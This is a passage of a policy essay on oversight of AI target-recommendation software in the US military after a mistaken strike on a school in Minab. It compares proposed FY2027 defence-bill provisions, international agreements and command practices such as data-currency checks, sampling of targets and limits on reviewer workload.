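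The Pentagon's civilian-harm work has shrunk over the same period. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that the department had lost or reassigned staff, stopped funding a platform for managing civilian-harm data, and let a senior steering committee stop meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and most of the policy formally remains in force. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a congressional commission in September that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to wrongly targeting civilians. The military will struggle to improve that ability without a working data platform.

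### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could close part of the gap through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The House and the Senate have each drafted AI provisions.

The May text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for target development. The revised policies would also have to set requirements for approval, testing, training, human intervention and audit records. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change."

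However, the provision leaves almost all the substance to the Pentagon. It requires "appropriate" rules on traceability, but it doesn't require anyone to know how old a target record is or require the Pentagon to suspend any current program while it writes the policy. The preceding section of the draft set a goal of putting new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to learn how a new model fails at military tasks.

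The Senate bill is more detailed. Its Section 1647, described in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", including the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". It would also require testing in realistic conditions, a repository of failures, and training in how to question or override AI outputs. The Arms Control Association notes that the office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

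This wording suits a weapon better than a target list. The people who approved the Minab strike could have intervened in it or stopped it at any point, but that power does little good if the people who hold it believe the target is valid. The Senate text requires records of the data and logic behind target selection. These would help investigators after a strike, but they would help reviewers before one only if the reviewers could see them and they included dates.

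According to Just Security, the bills don't specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. They don't limit the pace of operations or systematically require anyone to assess what an AI system might do to civilians before deploying it. They also don't fully address target development, the stage at which the wrong entry for the Minab school got into the system.

Separate bills from some senators come closer. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require systems to show operators, in near real time, the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". That could cover a ten-year-old record, if the Pentagon treated age as part of quality. But the bill applies to weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets, so the Pentagon could argue that it does not apply to Maven. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require further human review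 of uncertain or anomalous outputs, which would not help if the software gave an outdated record a high confidence rating.

Under Elissa Slotkin's bill, the Pentagon could get a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if its error rate was no higher than a trained person's. If Congress applied the same test to targeting software, it would also have to account for the number of targets nominated, because more nominations lead to more errors even at the same error rate.

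None of this is law yet. The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). The House passed its version on 22 July, eight days after the Senate fell short of the votes needed to begin debate (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill together with a stopgap spending bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Thune thought the defence bill could pass this way. Other lawmakers feared that divisions over its cost and the war in Iran would make it fail for the first time in decades (Jewish Insider, *So much to do, so little time*, 2026).

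Party leaders had not released the final text by then, so the public could not tell whether the AI provisions had survived. If the House provision becomes law around the end of the year, the new policy may not appear until about the start of 2028.

The previous year's act, already in force, created a steering committee on advanced AI and required a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to LawAI, a legal research group. A standard assessment could be useful, but a model that passes one can still be using data from an outdated database.

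### What other governments have agreed

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It also counts decision-support systems as military AI, so its scope is wider than that of Directive 3000.09. But it isn't legally binding, and it relies heavily on training, which reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's experiment.

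UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons also produced a draft that says states should reduce automation bias. The talks made little progress in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the 128 members of the underlying convention have to decide by consensus. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which may not be binding. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. Even a strong treaty from these talks would cover only autonomous weapons, so it would probably not apply to a system like Maven. Legal scholarship has also paid much more attention to autonomous weapons than to decision-support systems, according to Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025).

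The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to draft binding rules on autonomous weapons within a year, including a ban on using them against people, as Mother Jones reported in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Its position on decision-support software is less absolute. It accepts that the software can give commanders useful information, but insists that it should support human judgement rather than replace it, and that people must make the assessments the law of war requires.

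Also in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Their understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work, TechRadar reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Taken literally, the new understanding would permit the Minab strike, because people took part in every decision.

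Britain has one of the more general policies among allied forces. The Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) applies to AI across the armed forces, not just in weapons, so it avoids the American problem of deciding whether a program counts as part of a weapon. It makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI, but they aren't necessarily responsible for the records the AI uses, which may belong to another agency.

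### What a command can require of its own staff

Without waiting for a treaty or an act of Congress, a commander can adopt practices that could keep checks independent. The table compares these practices with what US targeting manuals already require and what members of Congress proposed in 2026.

| Practice | Already in the manuals | Proposed in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Certification for staff who estimate civilian casualties | Training to question and override AI outputs (Senate bill) |
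| Responsibility for keeping data current | Control over who may change a record | A commander accountable for each engagement (Schiff's bill) |
| Separate intelligence channel | Vetting by intelligence agencies, optional for most targets | None in the main AI provisions |
| Practice without the system | No set drill | Rules on "operational resilience" (House bill) |
| Limit on approvals per reviewer | None | None |
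| Authority to stop | The commander's duty to cancel an unlawful attack | The ability to intervene or terminate (Senate bill) |

Training has the most support. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that targeting and intelligence staff need specialised AI training. That training should cover what the software does not do. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and an hour spent correcting that misunderstanding might have been more useful than a general course on machine learning.

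Keeping data current looks like the cheapest improvement. For a hypothetical database of 30,000 target records, reviewing each site every two years at 15 minutes per site would take 3,750 hours a year, or about two full-time analysts. Some sites would also need new imagery, which costs much more than an analyst's time. But each record would have a named owner and a review deadline. Without an owner, an analyst who notices a new wall at a site may have nobody to tell.

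The intelligence agencies could not vet every target on a list of 1,000, but they could vet a random 50. If 5% of the list was wrong, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error, assuming they recognised every wrong target in the sample. Finding one would be a good reason to examine the other 950 more closely. The agencies would have to use evidence from outside the target database, because checking targets against the database itself would test only whether its records were consistent.

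A commander whose staff practised without the system would learn how much work they can still do. If a cell that handles 1,000 nominations a day with Maven manages only 30 by hand, the commander can decide in advance which 30 matter most. These drills would also show which skills people are losing. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study that loss of skills but would not require drills. A force should also practise with a display that is working but shows wrong information, because when the system is switched off, everyone knows that something has happened.

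Medicine offers a precedent for limiting approvals. US federal rules allow a technician to examine at most 100 slides by eye for cervical cancer in 24 hours, and require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technicians pass as normal. The task is similar to reviewing targets in that most items are fine, errors are rare and a missed one can kill.

Limiting how many targets each person reviews per day need not slow a campaign much. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described US forces using "over 2,000 munitions" on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. At a limit of 50 targets a day, ten people could have reviewed every target once in those four days, and 30 people could have reviewed each one three separate times. A limit would guarantee reviewers only time, though, and they would still need something to look at besides the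 shared display.

The authority to stop a strike matters most when doubts come from someone who can only advise the commander, such as a lawyer or an intelligence analyst. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If that is right, the warnings reached people who could have acted on them, but those who raised them had no power to hold the strike. A command could let any reviewer hold a planned strike until the objection is answered with evidence. Holding strikes on 2% of 1,000 targets would delay 20 strikes.

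### Whether more checks would cost lives

Armed forces have a serious reason to resist such rules, because delay can also kill people. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command has said that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that people remain responsible for using force. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

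Suppose enemy artillery is shelling a town and killing one person every ten minutes. Staff think they have found the guns, with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a strike on the wrong place would kill 20 civilians. An extra check would take 30 minutes and catch 80% of errors. On average, it would save 0.16 lives (1% × 80% × 20), but the shelling would kill three people in that time. The staff could justify only about a minute and a half of extra checking, perhaps enough for a second person to look at live video.

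Now suppose the target is a warehouse of missile parts, the chance of error is the same, and the commander waits a day for the same check. If the delay has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting the enemy use the missiles to kill 20 people, it causes 0.02 deaths on average, while the check prevents 0.16, eight times as many.

All these figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases would remain even if the figures changed a lot. That difference supports separate rules for planned strikes and urgent defence, which the law already allows because what is feasible depends on the circumstances. A rule would be foolish if it made an artillery crew wait for an intelligence agency, or if it let staff spend only 20 seconds on a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

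Some targets fall between the two. A mobile missile launcher may be part of a planned campaign but drive away within 20 minutes, and the first strikes of a war may protect people by destroying weapons before the enemy can fire them. It would therefore be better to base the required checks on the likely harm from waiting than on whether the target was on a list. Under that rule, US forces on the first day in Iran would have needed to treat a launcher on a road differently from a building in Minab, even if both were on the same list of 1,000 targets.

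Congress could also partly address Bender's worry about restrictions that outlast their purpose by requiring that somebody has observed a building's use within the past 30 days, through a source outside the target database. That rule would get easier to meet as satellites and software improved, without Congress having to loosen it, whereas a ban on a particular kind of model will go out of date quickly.
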